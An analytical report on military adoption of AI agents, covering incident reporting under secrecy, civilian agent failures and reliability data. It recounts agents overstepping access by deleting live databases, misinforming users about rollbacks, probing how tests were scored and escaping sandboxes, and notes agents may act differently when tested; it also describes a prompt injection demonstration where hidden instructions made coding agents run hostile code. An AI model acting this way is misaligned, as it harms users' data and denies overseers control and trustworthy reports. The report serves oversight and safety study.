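Every military procedure described here depends on people with the time and knowledge to disagree, and AI is reducing their number. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had required about 2,000 in 2003. Many of the 2,000 probably passed information along without checking it, but some would have known that a building had changed hands or that a report was a week old. A team of 20 is much less likely to include such a person.

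The time that AI saves could be used for better checks. Under US Army doctrine, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates. If a staff has 12 hours before an attack and an agent cuts the staff's planning time from four hours to one, the units gain three hours, which is enough for a proper rehearsal. But the commander could instead attack three hours earlier, and in a war there will often be a good reason to.

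Planting errors can give reviewers practice at finding rare mistakes and measure how many they miss. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans for both purposes. A headquarters that planted a wrong grid reference in a real order would need a very reliable way to remove it before anyone fired at that location.

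## Secrecy and learning from failure

A headquarters can test how well its staff check AI drafts by planting errors in them. Other headquarters can learn from a real error only if someone describes it outside the unit. Civilians regularly describe AI errors in public, often because they are angry. Soldiers on secret networks mostly can't, and the Pentagon has been slow to build another way to share these errors.

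### How civilian failures become public

Lemkin and Crane posted on X about their deleted databases. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada became public when a tribunal issued its decision. Reporters questioned New York's chatbot and found that it gave bad advice, and Anthropic published an account of its own shop's losses.

Public databases then collect these accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three reports. It names Cursor and Anthropic among the developers, PocketOS and Crane as the deployers, and car rental businesses among those harmed. An engineer considering Railway for data hosting can therefore look up what went wrong there. The OECD's monitor also relies on news reports, and its summaries can be wrong, as in the Replit case. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists narrower channels, such as MITRE ATLAS for attacks on AI systems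 and Mozilla's 0DIN bug bounty, which rewards people who find flaws.

*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that reporting to the main incident databases is voluntary and that the databases use different definitions of an incident. They usually miss failures that nobody posts or writes about.

Publicizing a failure can matter as much as reporting it. Railway left its delete command unchanged after an earlier customer reported a loss on its forum, but changed it within days of Crane's widely read post. Crane's loss also affected more people, so publicity may not fully explain the change.

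Companies also withhold a lot of information. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, Amazon disputes the press account of the Kiro outage, and Anthropic took almost three months to tell the Philadelphia police about a false tip. Outsiders can still reconstruct much of a civilian case because a customer or a court usually has some of the evidence.

### What classification does to a report

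Suppose a captain uses an agent on a secret network to plan a convoy, and the agent omits a bridge's weight limit. The captain notices an hour before the trucks leave.

The captain can tell the commander and the people who run the network about the error, but posting a screenshot of the plan would be a crime. US rules generally give a document the classification of its most sensitive fact, so a report that names the bridge and the route is probably secret too. The captain could safely share that "an agent omitted a constraint from a route plan", but an engineer would learn almost nothing useful from that.

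*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in protecting privacy. It recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each covers many cases. Such reports could show that omissions are common, but not why a particular agent missed a particular bridge.

A person needs a clearance, an official reason to see the full report and an account on the right network to read it. An Air Force planner who uses the same model on another network may have only the clearance. The Pentagon can also close a document to all foreign nationals, including allies. NATO has bought a version of Maven, so its officers could run into a fault that Americans found months earlier.

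The model's developer may not learn of the failure either, because it can't search records on a network it has no access to. The military, meanwhile, may know little about the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force complained in a response to GAO, the congressional auditor, that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. After the bridge error, the Pentagon would have the transcript but wouldn't know how the company trained the model.

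While a report waits for clearance, other units can repeat the error:

**expected repeats = other headquarters × failures per headquarters per week × weeks of delay**

Suppose 50 headquarters use the agent and each runs into the fault once every ten weeks on average. If a warning takes 12 weeks to reach the other 49, they will have had about 59 more failures by then, compared with about 5 if it takes one week. This assumes that nobody else spots the fault and works around it.

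Secrecy can also protect people from blame. US rules have long forbidden officials to classify information to hide mistakes, but outsiders can't easily check whether officials comply when they can't read the documents. In 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed in Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers. When the engineers' widows sued, the Air Force withheld the accident report because the flight had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1953. The report, since declassified, says very little about that equipment but does say that the Air Force had not made a required change to reduce the risk of engine fires. The families sued again and lost in 2005, partly because the Air Force might have been protecting details of the B-29 itself. Even with the whole report public, people disagree about whether the secrecy was justified.

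Members of Congress also struggle to find out about failures. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a September 2026 letter in which Democratic lawmakers told defence officials they worried that the rush to adopt AI might have led to faulty operations.

### The case for keeping failures secret

An enemy can learn what to exploit from a published failure. If the Air Force announced during a war that its planning tools ignored cloud cover, as they did in DASH-2, an enemy could move its missile launchers whenever the sky was overcast. If an attacker's message tricked a supply agent into diverting fuel, publishing the exact wording would let others copy it.

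Secrecy is less useful if the enemy can find the weakness itself. The models on GenAI.mil are versions of commercial products, so a foreign intelligence service can buy access to Gemini or ChatGPT and test how easily a user can pressure it. Hiding that sort of weakness mostly means that American clerks aren't warned about it. The case is much stronger for hiding which data a headquarters gives its agent, which units depend on the agent and who checks its work, because an enemy can't buy that information.

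A repair can also end the need for secrecy. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to its maker in private, then publish it after a repair or a fixed period, often 90 days. This would suit a fault like Railway's delete command. It would work less well for a model's tendency to break "never" rules in long sessions, because no single repair removes that tendency, so the secrecy might never end.

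An armed force can keep a failure secret from its enemies and still tell its own cleared staff, provided that someone has the job of telling them. The need for secrecy therefore doesn't justify hiding the bridge error from the next brigade.

### The Pentagon's record on collecting lessons

Most federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses. In July 2025 GAO reported that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses for 2024, nearly double the year before. The Pentagon is exempt. Ending the exemption would reveal little about AI in combat, because the lists cover only unclassified and nonsensitive uses, but it would show where the Pentagon uses AI for office work.

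Pentagon officials told GAO that their count of 378 AI uses was probably too low, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

In April 2026 GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases by the Pentagon and three other agencies. None of the four systematically collected lessons from such purchases, and officials said their policies didn't require it. GAO wanted lessons on matters like testing requirements and contract terms for data rights, and the Pentagon could share much of that without revealing anything about operations. The Department of Veterans Affairs had the same gap, so military secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

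GAO's October 2026 report covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office in charge of it had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that during this gap the Air Force had trouble learning about other organisations' practices while it set up its own oversight. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. The council has met again since, but still has no charter setting how often it must meet.

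In the summer of 2025 GAO also asked 10 military services, commands and agencies about one AI use each:

| Question about the selected AI use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |
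| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | 9 yes |

As GAO warned, ten examples can't represent the whole department. Some of the answers may also have changed since. The three "didn't know" answers are the most worrying for learning, because an office that doesn't monitor an agent's outputs may have no failures to report, classified or not. According to a Marine Corps response, Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment.

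The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's October recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. But Pentagon officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. The Pentagon only partially agreed with an earlier GAO recommendation to set a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce. It said it needed more money to carry this out, and by September 2025 it had sent no further information. GAO describes the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy as giving priority to speed.

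### How aviation learns without full publicity

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an approach clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. NASA runs it for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and reports are confidential, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. Pilots and controllers can report errors and near misses without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025). In practice, the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot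 reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes a report.

These reports can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. Airlines get a better estimate from the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the crew's errors and whether the crew catches them. A headquarters could similarly have an observer watch officers handle AI drafts. That would give a rough estimate of the share of errors officers catch, although the observer would miss errors that nobody in the room recognised.

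Armed forces already have a system for learning from crashes in partial secrecy. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause and can promise witnesses that the Air Force won't use their statements to punish them. A separate board gathers evidence for legal claims, discipline and the public. The Air Force shares the safety board's conclusions with people who fly or maintain the aircraft, but not with the public.

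The Supreme Court upheld this confidentiality in 1984. Captain Richard Hoover had suffered severe injuries while ejecting from an F-106 fighter, and he sued the companies that made the ejection equipment. The companies asked for the confidential statements he and an airman had given the safety investigators. The Air Force released the factual material but not the statements, and the court ruled that it could withhold them.

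An investigation of an agent's failure could be split in the same way. The logs, the instructions and the model version could go to engineers with security clearances at the company that made the model. Officers could tell the safety board in confidence whether they had read the draft before signing it, since few would otherwise admit that they had not.

But damage or injury usually triggers a military safety investigation, and an agent's error often causes neither. If the captain catches the missing weight limit, there is no accident to investigate.

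The military boards are also less independent than civilian ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation reporting works because airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate organisations, and that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An air force operates its aircraft, sets many of its own rules and investigates its own crashes. Its safety boards still produce useful lessons, probably because everyone involved wants to avoid the next crash. But officers may feel less urgency about an AI agent that gets one paragraph in fifty wrong.

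### Proposed reporting rules for military AI

US forces must report some kinds of harm, such as aircraft accidents and suspected violations of the law of war, whether or not AI was involved. No federal programme comprehensively tracked AI incidents as of June 2026, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but excludes systems used only for military purposes. Public rules that specifically require any armed force to report its AI failures are hard to find.

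A House subcommittee proposed a reporting requirement in May 2026. The proposal, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require prompt reports to a designated Pentagon official whenever an AI system caused unintended harm, went outside its approved limits or seriously degraded a mission. It would also cover near misses that could foreseeably have led to significant harm. The AI errors that the section chiefs caught at Fort Polk might well qualify.

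The official would look for trends and send out warnings. If a failure called for a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fix was in place before continuing to use the system. Congress would get an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary. The unclassified report would show the public the number of reported incidents and the recurring problems, without naming the bridge.

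The protection for people who report is weaker than in civil aviation, where the FAA often waives the penalty for the mistake itself. The Pentagon could not punish someone "on the basis of that report alone", but Wiley warns contractors that this may protect them less than they hope. An officer who reported pasting secret data into the wrong chatbot might still be punished for pasting it.

The programme would also need people to read the reports it receives. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting incident information does not by itself reduce risk. If one in a thousand of GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users filed a report each month, and each report took two hours to analyse, the analysis would take 1,000 hours a month, about twice what three full-time staff could do.

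The full committee approved its version of the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The bill was not yet law in early December, and negotiators can rewrite or drop a subcommittee's proposal before the final votes.

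A separate Senate bill, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would have to report worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that it was material. Banks argued that adversaries are trying to "exploit any weak link", which makes the fear of enemies a reason for more reporting, though only to the Pentagon.

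Both deadlines start at discovery, which can come late. Anthropic found a break-in by one of its models about seven months after it happened, and a seven-day deadline would not have shortened that delay. A company also can't report what its model does on a classified network if it never sees the records. The House proposal could help, because it calls for a way to share logs and model information when an investigation needs them.

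The House subcommittee also wants new models to reach the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. At that pace, officers may move to a new model before investigators finish explaining the old one's mistake. A report would at least have to record which version failed, so that readers could test whether the new one makes the same mistake.

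## What the cases share and how military use differs

Armed forces publish little about their AI failures, so civilian cases are still the best record of how agents go wrong. The table below compares the main cases and a small Australian one from August 2026, in which an assistant was booking gym classes for its user (GovTech Review, *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, 2026).

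| Case | Immediate cause | What failed to stop it | Recovery | Nearest military task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent ran a command on live data during a freeze | The freeze was only text, and test and live data shared a database | Rollback worked, though the agent had said it wouldn't | Keeping unit records after a cut-off |
| PocketOS | Agent deleted a disk to get past a login problem | An over-broad token and no delay on deletion | Two days, from the host's offsite copies | Running networks and supply databases |
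| Amazon's Kiro | Agent deleted a live system to fix it | An engineer's broad permissions and no second approval | 13 hours | Network maintenance |
| Anthropic's shop | Agent quoted prices without checking costs and gave in to customers | An instruction to make a profit | Money lost; later procedures helped | Sharing out scarce supplies |
| Air Canada | Chatbot gave a wrong refund rule | A link to the correct rule | A tribunal award | Questions about pay and allowances |
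| Cursor | Support bot invented a device limit | Nobody checked its emails | Apology, refund and a bug fix | Questions about maintenance |
| New York | Chatbot approved illegal practices | A warning that the bot contradicted | Closure almost two years later | Advice on rules of engagement |
| Hugging Face | Agents looked for clues to how a test was scored | A flawed sandbox and no monitoring | Sandboxes rebuilt after agents had taken private data | Cyber operations |
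| Philadelphia tip | Agent practised on a live police website | Nothing blocked the form | Police found it in spam 81 days later | Filing intelligence reports |
| Gym booking | Agent booked outside the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list | The booking system accepted the changes | The agent couldn't reverse them | Booking scarce seats on transport aircraft |

### Causes that recur

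At Replit, PocketOS and Amazon, the agent behind each deletion had more access than its task required. Broad access is the easiest setting to choose, and people tend to become enthusiastic about agents before anyone narrows that access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers before the PocketOS deletion. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a poster in the Pentagon, in the style of Uncle Sam, that reads "I want YOU to use AI".

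Armed forces have long experience restricting access, but a security clearance mainly governs what someone may read. An agent cleared to read every fuel record in a theatre of war may also be able to overwrite those records, unless an administrator restricts write access separately.

Rules that existed only as text didn't protect the data at Replit or PocketOS, and New York's chatbot contradicted the city's own warning.

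Both agents and people gave false information about the situation. Replit's agent misinformed Lemkin about the rollback, and Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's shop, invented an employee. People wrongly told Claude, in the instructions for its hacking tests, that it had no internet access.

These causes do more damage together. Suppose a supply agent has written orders to leave the reserve ammunition alone but has permission to release it. The agent receives a mistaken report that a brigade under fire has run out, so it sends the reserve, and a brigade that does need it an hour later gets nothing. Either an accurate report or a blocked permission would have prevented this. Nobody can guarantee accurate reports in a battle, but an administrator can block the permission beforehand.

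### When an enemy writes what the agent reads

Nobody in the ten cases is known to have tried to make an agent do harm. Anthropic's staff haggled with Claudius for fun, and the reporters who later forged board minutes wanted a story. A military agent will read intercepted messages, captured documents, social media posts, and reports from accounts the enemy may have taken over, and some of that material will be meant to mislead it.

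An enemy can use a planted document to try both to deceive a language model and to command it, because the model receives its orders and the documents it reads as text in the same session. Armies have long tried to deceive each other's staffs. In 1943 British intelligence left a corpse in uniform off the coast of Spain, carrying letters that pointed to Allied landings in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily. German commanders believed the letters and moved forces accordingly. But the letters could only change what the Germans believed, since no German officer would have obeyed an order he found in one.

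Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, demonstrated the second danger in 2026. They asked coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check someone else's software for security problems. Instructions hidden in the software led the agents to run hostile code on the user's computer despite the products' safeguards. The agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands, and the models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. The agents had been assigned to inspect suspicious material, as an agent in an intelligence section would be.

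The AI Now Institute concludes that developers cannot fix this flaw in the model itself, because models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises against using agents for national security at all. The proof of concept is good evidence that agents were vulnerable in mid-2026, but it can't show that the flaw is permanent or how often an attack would succeed. An agent that has to ask before running anything might have been safer, but Milanov and Khlaaf doubt that this would help much, since people working fast tire of approval requests.

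An enforced limit helps against planted commands but not against planted facts. If an enemy plants a false report that a bridge is down, an agent with perfectly chosen permissions may still reroute a convoy into an ambush. The traditional defence is to look for a second source that the enemy doesn't control.

Government cyber agencies are more cautious about agents than the Pentagon's posters suggest. In April 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never giving them broad access, and having system designers, not the agent, decide when a human must approve an action.

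In one of their scenarios, an agent handles a company's purchasing and has access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Nothing raises an alarm because the logs show a trusted agent doing what it normally does. In another scenario, agents under strain begin making false statements, which other agents believe and pass on. A military supply agent could fail in either way, and an officer reading the logs would have trouble distinguishing an attack from legitimate activity during a busy period.

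The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, encouraged defence-sector organisations to adopt the guidance. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which in June announced Agent Network, a project meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders. That is not a low-risk or non-sensitive task. The guidance is not binding, but the two announcements are hard to reconcile.

A low error rate is also less reassuring when there is an enemy, because the errors may be concentrated on one target. Suppose an agent sorts 2,000 reports a day and mishandles two of them (0.1%), which could be about anything. An enemy then plants 20 reports that fool the agent half the time. This adds ten errors, which might all concern the same river crossing on the same night, yet the overall error rate is still only about 0.6%, which a buyer might accept.

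Refusing to use agents has risks too, particularly on networks that other countries' agents may attack. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have AI models with strong hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security, while repeating its warnings about agents. An agent that scans a defender's own software for flaws and reports them to a person seems a reasonable compromise, provided it runs on a computer the defender can do without.

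### Time to check and the cost of waiting

Lemkin would have lost almost nothing by waiting an hour for somebody to check a command. A headquarters can lose lives through a wrong order or through a late one, so more checking isn't always safer. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on a comparison:

**check if: error rate × share of errors the check catches × harm per error > harm caused by the delay**

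Suppose 5% of an agent's draft orders contain a serious mistake, a ten-minute check catches 80% of these mistakes, and each uncaught mistake would kill ten people on average. The check then saves an average of 0.4 lives per order (0.05 × 0.8 × 10). It is worth doing for a convoy leaving tomorrow night, because the delay does no harm, but not for a warning about rockets already in the air, which could land before the check is finished.

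A headquarters can decide in advance which checks each kind of order gets, since nobody can work this out during an attack. It should also expect an enemy to exploit these rules, for example by making a planted report look urgent if urgent reports get the shortest check.

In *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), retired US Army colonel John Herrman describes two examples of delays caused by slow staff work. In January 2022, planners at XVIII Airborne Corps needed a Polish airfield to receive people evacuated from Ukraine. They expected the higher headquarters to have runway and fuel data, but it didn't. They spent most of a day searching scattered sources, then weeks sending people to inspect the sites. In Sudan in 2023, with Khartoum's airport blocked, days passed before anyone thought of hiring a bus to the coast and boats to Saudi Arabia. That route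 got hundreds of people out.

Herrman, now a co-founder of Exia Labs, which sells such tools, thinks an agent could have produced the answers in seconds. This is plausible for Sudan, where a tired team had overlooked an ordinary option, because fatigue doesn't affect a language model's ability to list every form of transport. The claim is weaker for Poland, because the planners found no substitute for visiting the airfields. An agent could have shortened the list of sites to visit, but if it had read an old survey and reported a cracked runway as sound, the planners might not have learned of the damage until a loaded transport aircraft used the runway.

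Herrman also describes a US rocket artillery battalion that in 2017 had been firing at Islamic State targets for weeks, apparently successfully and without complaints. The commander nevertheless had the unit assess the damage from every strike. The unit found that rockets from one area were landing five to ten metres off, because the targeting software and the launcher measured elevation from different baselines. No language model was involved, and the error was too small to notice during normal operations, but in a city it could have put a rocket into the wrong house. Herrman would like agents to do this kind of assessment continuously. That seems like one of the safer uses for them, since a false alarm leads to an investigation rather than a strike.

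Speed is most dangerous when both sides have it. Elise Annett and James Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, warn of machines reacting to each other faster than commanders can follow (*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, 2025). Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up within roughly half an hour. An exchange's automatic five-second pause in the main futures contract helped end the fall, but two opposing armies have no equivalent institution that can pause both.

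### Do better models make the old cases obsolete?

Models from late 2026 do so much better on Vending-Bench than those from early 2025 that some of the old failures, such as breaking down over a late delivery, are now mainly of historical interest.

The length of task that models can finish has grown even faster. In 2023 they had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert four minutes, Nichols notes from METR's measurements. By 2026 the figure had passed 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. But an even chance is a low standard for an ammunition plan. If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of work, the length of task that a model would finish 99% of the time would be much shorter:

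**length at 99% = length at 50% × ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5**

That gives about 14 minutes for a model with a 16-hour figure, up from three or four seconds in 2023. The proportional improvement is the same, but an officer delegating work would plan very differently around 14 minutes than around 16 hours.

Real failures are less regular than the formula assumes. According to Nichols, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, then failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A task's length or difficulty is therefore a poor guide to whether a given model can do it.

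Consistency has improved more slowly than ability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, and more slowly than accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Order matters when handling a supply request, because an agent should check the stock before promising a delivery, and Claudius lost money by promising first.

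The best recent measurement comes from Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), while the weakest of the 18 scored under 19%.

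All five leading agents scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so no group of questions was beyond them. This makes it harder to approve an agent for military use. If an agent failed the same tasks every time, a headquarters could identify those tasks in a single round of testing and give them to someone else. But an agent that usually succeeds at a task will often pass the test and fail later.

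These figures don't measure failure rates on ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions would be. This selection may also make newer models look better by comparison, because their errors weren't used to choose the questions. The exam tests single answers, without tools.

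Visual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. Luna, the agent that mistook an electrical cover for a coaster, had the same weakness. A military headquarters works from maps, symbols and drone images, so this weakness poses a greater risk there than in an insurance office.

The model was not the main cause of some of the older failures. Nine months after Replit's failure, an agent running on a much newer model deleted PocketOS's database. It could do so because the token and the delete command would have worked for any program that used them. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, was possible only because the agents were good at hacking.

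### The case that civilian failures understate the risk

The civilian agents failed under easy conditions. Their tasks resembled work that is common on the internet, their users had time to think, and much of the lost data was recovered. The argument is that a technology that can't be trusted to run a shop in peacetime will do worse in a war, where the situation is new and the enemy is trying to deceive it.

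Annett and Giordano argue that the commercial idea of agents as the "primary drivers" of decisions is wrong for military command. Companies value speed of deployment, whereas an armed force has to verify a system and answer for what it does. A company may welcome unprogrammed behaviour as a sign of intelligence, but Annett and Giordano call it "insubordination by algorithm" when it happens in a chain of command. They add that software needs to do more than trace an answer back to its data, because a list of sources doesn't explain why killing somebody was justified.

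Wilcox and Metcalf, who watched a team cling to a flawed AI plan at the Army War College, think careless users are only part of the problem. They expect a model to fail suddenly, not gradually, in an unprecedented situation. In their fictional opening story, an officer has 60 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a system, and she finds it hard to refuse because the system has been right all week.

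Models did much worse on MA-Bench when they had to infer something, which gives this argument some support. But it applies only weakly to much staff work, because fuel tables, march timings and the format of an order change little from one war to the next. These writers also don't want armed forces to do without AI. Annett and Giordano favour systems that assist human judgement, and Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to stop using a model when they no longer understand their own plan.

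### The case that civilian failures overstate it

Lemkin gave an agent he had used for about a week access to his live data. No competent commander would trust a new lieutenant that quickly. Armed forces have centuries of practice at getting reliable work from inexperienced and sometimes strange subordinates by testing them, limiting their authority and watching what they do.

Nichols, a major in the US Air Force, wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates. An agent should qualify for particular tasks, as a soldier does, and requalify whenever somebody retrains the model. Its orders should state in advance when to abort and when to escalate. He proposes giving about six officers each a unit of agents for a year, with ten people per unit. One of the ten would be a lawyer who sets boundaries before a mission, and another would certify the models. The units would start with intelligence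 and cyber work, would not use lethal force, and would record every order, model version and human intervention.

Nichols has tried a version of this at home, where dozens of agents on a rack of small computers search for underpriced AI hardware, even when he can't be reached. When they fail, he loses his own money. He admits that running agents in a basement is different from using them in battle, and that nobody audits him.

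The civilian tests provide better evidence. Software that withheld the tools for making changes prevented all unconfirmed changes, and Anthropic's shop did much better in its second phase. If companies can make such improvements with modest effort, the early failures are a poor guide to what would happen in a disciplined organisation.

Agents differ from soldiers in ways that weaken the comparison, and Nichols acknowledges some of them. Nobody can punish an agent, so all the responsibility falls on the officer who deployed it. Agents that share a model can also fail together. Nichols answers that shared flaws are easier to repair, but that assumes somebody finds the flaw first. His qualification tests would also prove less if agents behave differently when they detect a test, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn they may.

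The proposal also depends on lawyers and certifying officers, who are scarce, and GenAI.mil has far too many agents for each to have its own. Armed forces can qualify and supervise agents, but the Pentagon has so far mostly let people build them.

### The case that waiting is more dangerous

Every case in the table is a harm that an agent caused. Incident databases don't record harms that an agent might have prevented, such as an evacuation that left a day late because four planners were reading PDFs. Someone who judges agents from these records alone will miss their benefits.

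Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) consider a war with China in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, the full text of the CSIS report on smaller staffs. Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. A large headquarters is slow and easy to hit. They argue that a small one with agents could cut planning from days to minutes and keep working after an attack. An armed force that waits for perfect agents may lose to one that uses imperfect agents sooner.

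They compare three ways to use AI agents in a military staff. In one, each traditional staff section gets its own agent. In another, teams of agents produce rival plans and the commander chooses among them. In the third, which they prefer, a small human staff works continuously with agents that revise the plan as conditions change.

The evidence for that preference is thin. Experienced officers helped develop the designs in three workshops, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored them against a blockade, a missile campaign and an invasion drawn from Chinese doctrine. Language models may be poor at judging how well a staff that relies on language models would fight. The Pentagon's AI office supported the report, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells such systems to the military. None of this makes the argument wrong, and large headquarters are vulnerable regardless of how the models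 scored the alternatives.

Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that reliance on AI gives China more to attack, and want officers who can audit an agent's advice and take over when networks fail. Taking over would be difficult for a much smaller staff. If 20 people use agents to do the work of 200, they can't do it by hand when the agents stop.

### The facts that divide them

All of these writers want people to keep authority over decisions, so they differ less about principle than their titles suggest. They make different assumptions about a few matters of fact:

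| Question | Annett and Giordano; Wilcox and Metcalf | Nichols | Jensen and Strohmeyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does good performance in tests carry over to war? | Poorly, because war is full of new situations | Well enough, if commanders test agents on real missions | It can, with constant wargames and retraining |
| Can limits contain a bad agent? | Not if it acts faster than people can understand | Yes, with tool limits, kill switches and a responsible officer | Yes, with hardened networks and records of how agents reach their advice |
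| How much is speed worth? | Less than the ability to slow down and judge | A lot when a unit is cut off from its commander | Enough to make up for a smaller force |

The question about testing is the easiest to investigate. An armed force could qualify agents in one exercise, then give them a second one with unfamiliar events, damaged data and a team planting false reports. If the agents scored about as well in the second exercise, Nichols would have the better argument. A human staff should face the same second exercise, since officers also do worse when somebody is deceiving them.

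Containment is harder to settle by experiment, because a test can reveal a way around a limit but can't prove that none exists. Still, a commander would learn more from how many ways around the limits a skilled team finds in a month, and whether that number falls after repairs, than from either the AI Now Institute's warning or a successful year in a basement.

The value of an agent's speed depends on how much of an operation's time goes to planning. Herrman recalls that in September 1918 George Marshall, then an American staff officer in France, had to move 600,000 troops, 3,000 guns and 90,000 horses about 50 miles in two weeks. An agent that wrote the movement plan in a minute would have spared him some hard thinking, but the move itself would have taken just as long. In air defence or cyber operations, by contrast, deciding can take longer than acting, and saving a few minutes may determine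 the outcome.
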